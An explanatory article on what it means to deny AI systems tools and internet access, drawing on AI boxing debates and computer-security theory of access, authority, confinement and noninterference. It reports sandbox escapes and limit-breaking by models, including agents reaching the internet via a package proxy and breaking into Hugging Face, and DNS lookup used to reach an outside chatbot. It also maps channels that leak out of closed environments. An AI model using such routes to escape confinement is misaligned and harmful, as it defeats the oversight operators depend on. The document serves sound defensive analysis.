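# Restricting AI systems' access to tools and the internet, and what counts as access

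## What it means to deny an AI system tools and the internet

An AI system denied tools and the internet can read questions and write answers, but it cannot operate anything else, such as a web browser, a command line, a bank account or a laboratory machine. The reasoning is that a system that can only talk has fewer ways to do harm than one that can act. Writers on AI safety have debated such restrictions since at least 2002, mostly under the name "AI boxing". Companies apply versions of them today, loosely in some products and more strictly when they test what a new model can do.

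A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. When a product such as ChatGPT or Claude searches the web or edits a file, ordinary software around the model does the searching and editing. A developer who wants to deny the model access therefore has to restrict that software and the machines and networks it runs on.

### How text becomes action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up the temperature in Paris and email it to a colleague, Bob. The assistant's developer has written two tools. A tool is a program that an AI system can call to read or change something outside its own text. One of these tools fetches the weather for a given place, and the other sends an email. Both come from the sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers.

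The developer's program first sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools, with a name, a short description and the required inputs for each. The model receives this list as text, which OpenAI inserts into the instructions before the conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The model could then give an ordinary answer, but in this case it generates a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the place. The call has no effect until the program reads it and runs its own weather code, which returns 25 degrees. The program sends the model the whole exchange again with the temperature added, and the model generates a second call, which names the email tool and gives Bob's address and a line of text. The program sends the email and returns a confirmation to the model. On the third round the model writes a sentence for the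 user, and the program stops.

An AI model is an agent when it runs in a loop like this one, choosing tool calls, seeing the results and continuing. The loop can last three rounds or several hundred. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, and somebody's code carries it out.

The simplest way to deny access is to send the model an empty list of tools. The model can still claim to have sent an email, but no email is sent. A developer can also keep the tools on the list and have the program ask the user for approval before it executes a call. This second method depends on the user's attention. In its documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes software, Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" look less closely at what they are approving.

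Both methods get harder once the list includes a general-purpose tool. The weather tool does one thing, but a command line can run any program on the machine and a browser can operate any website, so allowing even one such tool may give the system access to nearly everything. Developers therefore run these tools in a sandbox, a computing environment where programs can reach only what the developers have expressly allowed. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer but change files only in the folder where the agent is working. It also restricts which network addresses they can contact. Anthropic treats the file limits and the network limits as a pair. An agent hijacked by an attacker could send the user's secret keys to a stranger if the network were open, and it might open the network itself if it could rewrite system files.

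The weather service in the Paris example runs on someone else's server, so reaching it takes an outbound connection, which is any network path through which something inside a sandbox can send data out. Even a request for the temperature sends some data out. The developer can permit this destination by adding it to an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions that excludes everything else. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list. A proxy is an intermediary server that makes requests on behalf of a machine that may not make them itself. This one compares the name of each requested site with the allowlist, then passes the request on or blocks it. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it controls where data may go without examining the contents.

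Allowlists vary greatly in length. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user who turns on internet access for Codex, the company's coding agent, can start from an empty list, choose a preset of about seventy domains from which programmers commonly download software, or permit every site. All three settings count as "internet access: on", but they let the agent reach very different numbers of sites.

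It also matters whose computer runs the tool. Some of the tools Anthropic offers developers, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and their results reach the model without passing through the developer's program. If a developer blocks web access on all its own machines but leaves web search enabled, the model can still read the web.

### The harms in view

People who propose such restrictions have at least four kinds of harm in mind, and each calls for a somewhat different cut.

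Accidents are the most ordinary kind of harm. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. These agents had tools that could take irreversible actions. Removing the tools that make changes and leaving the ones that only read helps a good deal against this kind of harm.

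Some misuse comes from users, as when attackers used code-running agents for cyber espionage in 2025. Some comes from third parties, who plant instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will read and follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. Criminals have used manipulated agents to obtain sensitive information and to transfer cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stein points out that such an attack requires the agent to encounter the planted text, which is more likely on the open web, and to have a tool for acting on it. A rule that allows all reading therefore leaves agents exposed to planted text.

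Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The thief may be an outside intruder, an employee, or software already inside the company, but in every case the copy has to leave the company's systems, so outbound traffic needs to be controlled. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

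The last harm is deliberate action by a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic now lists "our own models hacking out" of its systems among the risks it has to plan for. It has also deliberately tried to produce such a model by training one on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It then gave that model simulated tools, with a second language model generating every response. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Because Anthropic set out to build a bad model and every target was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. It does show that flawed training can produce a system that looks for gaps in its confinement. A restriction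 on such a system has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, which is much harder than preventing accidental harm by a clumsy system.

Stein argues that an erroneous or misaligned agent with only reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves". This is roughly the argument for denying AI systems tools and internet access. The early literature on boxing is largely a debate over whether a system that can deceive users could get them to act for it, which would defeat the restriction.

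### From the sealed box to the connected model

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a recurring dispute. One side proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, connected to the world only by a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would persuade the programmers to release it, even "through a text-only terminal". The first side cannot imagine being persuaded. Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter with a game in which he played the AI and the sceptic played the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper refused to release the AI.

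He played twice that year, against Nathan Russell in March for ten dollars and David McFadzean in July for twenty. He later ran three more games, and another enthusiast, Justin Corwin, ran 26. The human guards let the "AI" out in many of the games, but not all, according to *AI boxing*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place.

These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". The rules kept the conversations secret, so nobody can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers, and Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine giving in. A human playing an AI also tells us little about an actual one. But the games drew attention to the possibility that an AI could persuade the person reading its screen to let it out, which sealing the hardware cannot prevent.

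The game's detailed rules are also still relevant. Yudkowsky wanted to test persuasion alone, so he ruled out victories by other means. He gave two examples of concessions that "a real AI could obviously use to get loose". In one, the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device. In the other, the gatekeeper grants "input-only access" to the internet, over a connection that can send requests for web pages. Neither would count as a win, because the gatekeeper had not knowingly let the AI go. Yudkowsky had therefore recognized by 2002 that an AI could get out of a text-only box through designs that people go on to build or through web access meant only for reading.

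Later proposals tried to make the confined system useful. The LessWrong entry collects several measures, among them physical isolation with "zero control of any machinery", limits on what passes between the system and people in either direction, and periodic erasure of its memory. An oracle is an AI system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions; Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked on how to control one. A related proposal, "tool AI", imagined a system that works out options and displays them, leaving its user to choose and act. (The word has since changed sides. In that phrase the AI is the tool, whereas in current usage tools are what the AI calls.)

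These schemes all assumed that the system would start in the box and that letting it out would be a separate, major decision. Commercial development went differently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers' effort moved between 2022 and 2026 from the model's weights, to the text given to it, to the surrounding software that supplies memory, tools and permissions, which engineers call the harness. Each step made the product more useful, and developers did not have to persuade a gatekeeper to allow it. Developers now train models to use tools. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, including those for a command line, a desktop and a browser.

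Stein's study covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the predominant standard for connecting tools to models. Over that period, the share of downloads that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded, so the figures describe what people equipped their agents to do.

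### Where things stand in late 2026

Consumers are now giving AI systems access to tools, as programmers did before them. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. *Qui pilote les agents ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes how Emma Roth, a journalist at *The Verge*, connected Muse to her Gmail account to delete messages she did not need, and to her Amazon account to find clothes in her size. She removed the items she did not want and approved the order herself. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) expect software acting for people to account for a growing share of internet traffic. They compare such software to a broker or an estate agent, who acts for a client and may serve the client badly without meaning to.

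It is hard to tell from outside how confined these products are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, and the researchers found a sandbox or similar isolation described for only nine. The index includes only products that can choose tools and change things on a computer, so these counts don't describe AI products in general. A company may well also isolate an agent without saying so. Practice differs even among the best-known agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works on a hosted virtual computer, has limited network access from its command line, and asks before it completes a purchase. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, works on its own once started, and the researchers found no sandbox documented for it.

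Some coding agents have no internet access by default. OpenAI gives Codex full access during the set-up phase of a cloud task, then turns it off by default. It also keeps the network off by default when Codex runs commands on a user's own machine. The user can switch access on in both cases.

The strictest version of the rule applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, especially tests of whether a model can break into computers. Companies often remove the usual safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full capabilities, so the closed environment provides most of the protection. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its outside testers to run all such evaluations by default in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and to verify the setup before each one. The only connection it permits is to the model's own API, the interface through which programs send a model text and receive its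 replies. This connection is unavoidable when the model runs on the company's servers and the sandbox contains only the machine where its tool calls run. OpenAI (2026) described a similar arrangement for its own benchmarks, but the exception there was a proxy through which models could install software packages.

Anthropic and OpenAI issued these descriptions after models under test had reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be closed. The weak point in OpenAI's case was the package proxy. In Anthropic's four cases, the machines had mistakenly been online all along, although the model had been told in its prompt that they were offline.

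"No internet access" can describe a model with no tools, a coding agent whose user has not turned on internet access, or a test machine with one permitted connection. In each case, a person or another program still receives the text the system produces and may act on it. The phrase therefore leaves open which routes to the outside world a developer must cut before "no access" is true.

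## Direct access and indirect influence: definitions from computer security

Computer scientists needed a definition of access once several people shared one machine, because one user could destroy another's files by accident or on purpose. The definitions they wrote in the 1970s and 1980s apply fairly well to AI systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the software around it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may use. It compares a tool call to a program's request to the kernel.

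### The access matrix

In *Protection* (1971), the computer scientist Butler Lampson found that a single table, now called the access matrix, could describe almost all the protection schemes then in use. The table has a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (anything that needs protection). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "write". Subjects also appear as columns, since one program may have the right to start or stop another.

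*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives an example in which two running programs, Sam and Joe, start with no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so owns them. Sam then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | none | none | own | own |
| **Joe** | none | none | execute | read |

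If Joe tries to write to Data, the system looks up the cell in Joe's row and Data's column, finds no "write" in it and refuses. In these terms, an AI system without tools is a subject whose row is empty except for one cell, which contains the right to send text to the program that displays it.

### Permission and authority

A subject can affect an object even when the cell for that pair is empty. Mark Miller, who works on secure programming languages, made this point with Jonathan Shapiro in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) and at more length in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). In his example, a program called Alice is allowed to write to the file that lists a Unix computer's user accounts, and a program called Bob is not. But Bob is allowed to send messages to Alice, and Alice writes into the file whatever text Bob asks for, so Bob can decide what the file contains.

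Miller says that Bob lacks permission to write to the file but has authority to do so. Permission covers what a program may do to objects it can reach directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs acting within their own permissions. Bob's authority rests on two permissions and on Alice's habit of doing what Bob asks. An access matrix would record only the permissions. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both notions for a small programming language.

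Direct access is the ability to read or change a system through one's own calls to it, and it corresponds to what Miller calls permission. Indirect influence is the rest of what he calls authority, the effects that occur because other programs or people act on one's output. Some recent writing on AI agents uses "authority" differently. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), it means what the people responsible for an agent have authorized it to do, which may be far less than what the agent can bring about.

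Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the privileges its job requires. Miller points out that nobody has settled whether "privilege" here means permission or authority. A company could give its chatbot only the permissions it needs and still leave it with a great deal of authority.

Measuring authority is harder than measuring permission. An analyst can read current permissions directly from the matrix, but Miller classes this as unsafe because it would never reveal the arrangement between Alice and Bob. Calculating Bob's exact authority is intractable because it depends on how every program along the way will behave, so an analyst can only overestimate it. The crudest overestimate assumes that any subject might do anything its permissions allow, and follows every chain of permissions. Knowing how some of the programs behave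 allows a tighter estimate. Miller writes the relationship as EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA, meaning that the eventual authority (EA) lies inside the estimate based on behaviour (BA), which lies inside the estimate based on topology (TA), the pattern of connections alone. Bob cannot affect an object outside either estimate, but he might be able to affect one inside both.

### A chatbot drawn as a graph

The estimate based on connections is easy to work out by hand, using a diagram in which each program, file or person is a node and an arrow runs from A to B if A's output can change B's state. The model has direct access to the nodes one arrow away. It could influence, at most, the nodes it can reach by following any number of arrows.

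For example, a programmer who maintains an online shop might use a chatbot that has no tools. The programmer asks it for help with code, copies some of its suggestions into the shop's software, and sometimes consults a printed manual.

| Node | Its arrows lead to | Steps from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | chat application | 0 |
| Chat application | model, conversation log, user | 1 |
| Conversation log | nothing | 2 |
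| User | chat application, shop's code | 2 |
| Shop's code | live shop | 3 |
| Live shop | customers, user | 4 |
| Customers | live shop | 5 |
| Printed manual | user | no path |

The model has direct access to one node, the chat application. It can influence five others only indirectly: the log, the user, the code, the live shop and the customers. The manual is the only node it cannot reach, because the user reads it but nobody writes in it.

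Now suppose the developer adds a tool that lets the model edit the shop's code. The number of nodes under direct access rises from one to two, but the number within reach stays at six, even though the model can now change the shop without the user reading the change first. Counting only direct access would also be misleading, because it would leave out the customers, whom the original chatbot could already influence indirectly. Anyone assessing a restriction needs both numbers, and also needs to know which people or systems are on each path.

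If the user stops copying suggestions into the code, one arrow is removed and the model's reach falls from six nodes to three. A check on the path leaves every arrow in place but can block a particular effect. For example, if a test program rejects any new code that would alter prices, and does so before the code reaches the live shop, the model can no longer change prices by that route. Miller's tighter estimate takes such checks into account, so its accuracy here depends on how reliable the test program is.

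According to Miller, permission (direct access) depends on where the analyst draws the line between the platform and the programs running on it, while authority stays the same wherever the line falls. This matters for AI models because other software carries out their tool calls. If that software is treated as a separate program, a model with a hundred tools has direct access only to the software that reads its text. If the software executes every call automatically, it makes sense to treat it as part of the platform and count each tool as direct access. A company that says its model has "no direct access" to something should therefore say where it has drawn this line.

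Following the arrows backwards shows what can affect the model. Every node except the log has a path to the model. The manual can influence the model through the user's questions, although the model cannot influence the manual. Restricting what a system can change may therefore leave most of what it can learn unrestricted.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A graph like this includes only the arrows someone thought to draw. Miller and Shapiro limit their analysis to "overt" causation, meaning effects that travel by routes the system's rules provide. Lampson had already examined the other routes in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

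Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading anything the customer had not given it. He wanted to know how to stop it from passing on the data it did receive. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence. He called a program confined if it could not transmit information to any program except its caller.

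Lampson sorted the leaks he could think of into three categories. A storage channel is a place, such as a file, where the service can leave data for its owner to collect. A legitimate channel is an output the service has to produce anyway, such as the bill, which the owner must see and whose figures could encode something about the customer's data. A covert channel is one that nobody meant for communication, such as the service's effect on the machine's speed, which other programs can observe. A chatbot has all three. Its conversation log is a storage channel, its answer is a legitimate channel, and the time it takes to reply could serve as a covert channel.

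The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson judged this sufficient but "quite impractical", because a program needs the operating system even to read a file, and he had found that such harmless-looking requests could leak information. His next rule was transitivity, which requires that if a confined program calls another program the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined as well. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them and that the operating system slow the program down if necessary to make its behaviour match what the customer specified. He expected this to be demanding, and offered the easier alternative of accepting some leakage but limiting the amount. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975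 reply that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would make the system unreasonably slow.

Lampson's definition exempts the caller, which made sense for his problem because the caller was the customer he wanted to protect, who had paid for the output. When the confined program is an AI system, the caller is its user, and in the shop example the system reaches everything else through the user. If we apply the transitivity rule to people, the user has to be either confined or trustworthy. The dispute behind Yudkowsky's boxing games was about whether any human gatekeeper could be trusted in that position.

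Limiting the amount of information that can leak does apply to AI. A system that chooses its answer from N possibilities sends at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 prepared sentences carries at most ten. A free-text reply of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, could carry up to 16,000 bits. Restricting the output this way makes it much harder to send out a stolen file or a working program. It gives less protection against bad advice, since a single wrong "yes" can cause harm if the question is whether to open a valve.

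### Noninterference, and why a useful system violates it

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the idea of having no effect on someone an exact form in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They model a system as a machine that receives commands from its users one at a time and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. In a slightly simplified notation, let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has processed w, and let purge(G, w) be the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

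out(u, w) = out(u, purge(G, w)) for every user u in G′ and every sequence w.

The condition is that deleting everything the first group ever fed into the machine would make no difference to what anyone in the second group sees. It has to hold for every possible sequence of commands, so good behavior during a test does not show that a system meets it. For a confined AI system, the commands to delete are the text the model emits and any tool calls it makes.

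In a sequence of three commands, a user asks a question, the model writes an answer, and the user opens the reply. The model interferes with the user because deleting its command would leave the user with an empty reply. It would satisfy noninterference only if the user always saw the same screen whatever the model wrote, even if it wrote nothing. Any AI system that gives somebody useful answers therefore violates noninterference toward that person.

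The philosopher David Chalmers reached the same conclusion without the formalism in 2010. He considered a "leakproof singularity", in which people develop machines far more intelligent than themselves inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He called a truly leakproof version "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system must affect us to be useful or interesting, and as soon as we observe the system, information has left the simulation.

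Chalmers also made a stronger claim, that a vastly superhuman system that communicated with us and wanted to get out would succeed. He thought that even without conversation, it could work out human psychology from texts and behave in ways that would lead observers to let it out. He inferred that a leakproof design would also have to keep information about us from getting in. None of this follows from the noninterference argument, which establishes only that some influence must exist. The stronger claim depends on how far intelligence translates into power over people. For earlier and weaker systems, Chalmers still recommended confinement in virtual worlds, which he considered almost certainly safer than physical bodies and useful for gaining time to observe the systems.

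Noninterference can hold even when a model influences others through a user's commands, which matters for systems without tools. Suppose the user in the shop example reads the chatbot's answer and types a line of it into the code. That line is one of the user's commands, so it stays in the sequence when we delete the model's commands, and the customers see the same shop. Formally, the model interferes with the user and the user interferes with the customers, but the model doesn't interfere with the customers. If the user instead presses a button that copies the answer into the code, deleting the answer leaves nothing to copy, and noninterference fails.

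Goguen and Meseguer deliberately did not assume that influence passes automatically along a chain, and they criticized methods that do for producing many supposed flows that cannot occur. A drawback is that their condition takes whatever people decide to type as given. It can show that no machine carries the model's output to the customers, but not that the model's advice never affects them. To include the advice, an analyst would have to treat the user as part of the machine, with commands that depend on what was on the screen.

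### Whether a right can spread

The permissions described so far are fixed, but in real systems they change, as when Sam gives Joe the right to read a file. A developer may want to know in advance whether any series of legitimate changes could give an AI system a right it should not have. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system.

In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands for altering the access matrix. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a series of basic operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. A command "leaks" a right if it enters it into a cell that did not contain it before. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands ever leaks it. (A leak in this sense can be entirely proper. Sam's gift to Joe was one.)

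The proof shows that an access matrix can simulate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a long tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject and give each subject ownership of the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the state of the machine. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes a few rights and enters others. When the head moves past the last cell used, a command creates a new subject. One right stands for the machine's final state, so it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so no procedure can decide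 safety for every matrix.

The proof needs both commands that do several things at once and an unlimited supply of new subjects. Removing either one makes the question decidable. If every command performs only a single basic operation, any possible leak must show up within a limited number of steps. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects an error in the original proof about how hard this case is. If no command can create anything, there are only finitely many matrices to check, although the check may take impractically long. Safety remains undecidable if deletions are forbidden and rights can only accumulate, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes.

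Designers can also choose rules that make the question easy. In 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. The systems that Miller and Shapiro favour also have such a rule. A program can get access to an object only by creating the object, by receiving access when the program is created, or by getting access from a program that already has it. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can therefore never become connected. Miller complains that people often misread the 1976 theorem as meaning that safety is never decidable, when it shows only that safety is undecidable under some sets of rules.

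The theorem gives reason to be careful about how AI agents' permissions change. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) observes that access-control research has assumed that somebody explicitly assigns the right to change permissions. In coding agents, anyone who can answer a prompt has that right. A user who thinks they are approving one action may be changing the permissions for later ones.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, proves that no checker can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. A developer can still put a program between an agent and its tools that examines each call as the agent makes it and refuses the forbidden ones.

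### Stating the permitted routes

If no useful system can have zero influence, a definition of restricted access can list the permitted routes of influence and exclude all others. Goguen and Meseguer formalized this idea as channel control. Two groups communicate only through a channel A, which is a set of commands, if deleting every command outside A that either group gave makes no difference to what the other group sees. For a chatbot, A would contain a single command, "send text to the chat application". The model may then influence its user as much as its answers allow. The process running the model breaks the rule if it also writes a file or contacts a server and anyone outside could see a difference as a result.

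Engineers who build agents face the same choice when they use information-flow control, which labels data by origin and restricts where data with each label can go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that conservative restrictions can keep agents from finishing legitimate tasks, such as those that require following instructions in outside documentation or releasing some sensitive information. Designers therefore allow two kinds of exception. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Good design can reduce the need for exceptions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that confining sensitive tools to particular agents in a group can preserve more of the group's usefulness.

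Listing the tools an agent may use is often not enough to limit what it does. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that permission to send mail does not specify which mail, and that two agents permitted one purchase each will make two purchases between them. They propose to define an agent's authority for each task as a set of effects: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. They prove that a system that checks every action against this set would keep the agent within it, provided that each tool's effects are described accurately. They have not measured how this works in deployed systems. Describing every tool's effects accurately is also hard, and nobody could fully describe the effects of giving text to a person.

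For the shop's chatbot, such a definition might permit the model to send text to the chat application, and the application to show that text to the user and store it in the log. It would forbid any program to execute the text and allow only the user to add code to the shop. An engineer could check whether the machines follow most of these rules. The last rule leaves a known route from the model to the customers through the user, and how much influence the model has on them by this route depends on how carefully the user reads the code.

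## The connections a closed environment keeps

The shop's chatbot has no tools, so the list of its permitted routes is short. An agent that writes and runs code needs a machine to run the code on, software libraries, and somewhere to put the results. Developers often call such a machine "offline" or "isolated" if its programs cannot browse the web, but it usually still has several connections to other machines, some of which are on the internet.

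### How far an outbound request gets

Suppose an agent in a sandbox writes a program that tries to download a file from example.org. Networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so the program first looks up the address for that name on a name server. It then calls the kernel to open a connection to that address on port 443, the number web servers use for encrypted traffic. Once the connection is open, the program sends a request containing a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something) and the path to the file. A developer can block the download at any of these steps, and has more information at the later ones.

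*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents' code that works at several of these levels. The kernel enforces the rules a developer can set before the program starts, such as which folders the program may write to and which ports it may use. These checks add almost no delay, but port rules are crude because a program allowed to use port 443 can contact any encrypted website.

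Sandlock enforces rules about particular destinations through a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. When the agent's program tries to connect, the kernel holds the attempt while the supervisor compares the address with an allowlist. If it is listed, the supervisor makes the connection from its own copy of the address, so the program cannot swap in a different one after the check. Sandlock also looks up each permitted name only once, at the start, and keeps the result, so whoever controls the name cannot later redirect the program to another machine. A developer cannot permit "every site ending in example.org", because each name has to correspond to an address that the supervisor can check.

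However, many services can share one address. Wang and Zheng warn that an agent allowed to contact OpenAI's servers might be able to reach an attacker's service through the same address. A proxy can make finer distinctions because it reads the request. For instance, it could let the agent fetch pages from a documentation folder but block it from submitting anything there. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can decrypt it and read the method and path only when the sandboxed program trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Without that certificate, Sandlock falls back on the address rule. Even a proxy that reads methods and paths will let a stolen key through if the agent puts it in a permitted upload.

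### Requests that no rule mentions

An allowlist blocks any request that nobody anticipated, while a blocklist, which names what to refuse and permits the rest, lets it through. Developers also notice omissions from an allowlist sooner, because the task fails when the agent can't reach a site it needs. If they forget to add a harmful site to a blocklist, an agent may use it for months before anyone notices.

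Many systems mix the two. Sandlock refuses every network destination that is not on its list, but for system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel, it blocks a fixed set, supervises some others and allows the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes another mixture, used in a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic let the model search the web during the exam but blocked sites known to discuss the test, since they might give away answers. Such a blocklist is bound to miss some pages, so Anthropic also had a second model read every transcript for signs of copied answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong.

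In the same exam, the tool that fetches pages could retrieve only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on earlier pages, so its allowlist grew as the model read. Anthropic adopted this rule after finding in internal tests that a model could use an unrestricted fetch tool to get around the sandbox's network limits, because the tool ran outside the sandbox, where those limits did not apply.

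### What usually stays open

| Connection | Why operators keep it | What can pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | The model often runs on other machines, which need the results of its tool calls | Anything the agent reads in the sandbox, and commands in return |
| Package mirror | Most programs depend on libraries that other people wrote | Requests for packages, and other people's code in return |
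| Name lookup | Programs refer to destinations by name | The names a program asks about, which can contain other text |
| Shared storage | Tasks need input files, and people need the results | Files that other users or agents can open |
| Logs | People and monitoring programs check what the agent did | Whatever the agent writes or does |
| Tools the provider runs | Search and page fetching work from the provider's servers | Search terms and addresses, and pages and files in return |

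Name lookup is easy to overlook because it seems only to prepare for a connection. But a name server that doesn't know a name forwards the query to other servers, so the query itself leaves the closed environment. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used name lookup to reach a chatbot on another network.

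A sandbox can often work without looking up host names itself if its proxy does so. A developer's test results in the OpenAI Developer Community's *Responses API Outage* (2026) suggest that OpenAI's hosted command-line tool works this way. Every request failed when the network was set to "disabled" because the container could not look up the host name. With the network set to "allowlist", a request that bypassed the proxy failed for the same reason. These are one user's notes on a fault, so they are weak evidence about the tool's design.

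Developers sometimes include shared storage on purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, five agents work on the same program, each with its own copy, and exchange code through Git, a system for keeping and merging versions of files. Logs are the one item on the list that a cautious developer would want to keep in any design, because an environment that sent out no records would be more tightly closed but much harder to supervise. In July 2026, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing on its research network.

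### ChatGPT's code container

ChatGPT runs the code it writes in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, tested the container's limits in January 2026 because he could find no documentation of its new features. Programs in the container could not make outbound requests, but pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages, both worked. When Willison asked ChatGPT to install a single package, the log showed 41 packages added in two seconds.

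To find out how the packages got in, Willison asked ChatGPT to explore its own environment. It listed settings that directed the installers to a proxy inside OpenAI's network instead of the public registries where programmers publish packages. One setting gave the network's mode as "caas_packages_only". This part of the account depends on a model's report about its surroundings, but it fits what Willison saw the installers do. Willison called the proxies "curated" in a shorter summary, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* (2026).

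Files could also enter the container through a separate tool, container.download, which saves a file from a public web address. Willison pointed the tool at a server whose logs he could read, and found that the request came from a machine in Microsoft's cloud and was identified as ChatGPT's. When he tried to make the tool fetch an address that ChatGPT had put together itself, the download failed with an error because the address had not been viewed in the conversation before. This rule resembles the one Anthropic uses in its exam, and makes it harder to smuggle out private data inside a web address.

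Code in this container can connect directly to one outside machine, the package proxy, but not to the internet. The packages themselves come from the internet, where strangers wrote them, and they run as soon as a program in the container uses them. If the proxy works as intended, the container can send out only requests for named packages. This amounts to read-only access to one section of the internet, and OpenAI decides how large that section is.

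The download tool gives broader access, because ChatGPT can choose a public file anywhere on the web and OpenAI's software carries out the call automatically. The model therefore has direct read-only access to the web, and "no internet access" would be true only of the Python programs in the container.

The answer also changes from one version to the next. When OpenAI first released the tool, it had neither network access nor package downloads, but Willison found in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* that users could bring in outside software by uploading package files, which ChatGPT would install. When Willison (2026) tested OpenAI's products again in August, package installation in ordinary ChatGPT seemed to have stopped working, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026), while ChatGPT Work, a newer product for paying subscribers, ran code in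 an environment with real internet access.

### Connections that belong to a permitted service

In July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents without direct internet access reached the internet through a package service they had permission to use. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The service was Artifactory, which Fortune (2026) describes as a package registry cache proxy made by JFrog. It keeps copies of public packages so that machines inside a company don't need to fetch them from outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had opened this route so that models could install certain software, and that Artifactory had its own internet access for downloading packages.

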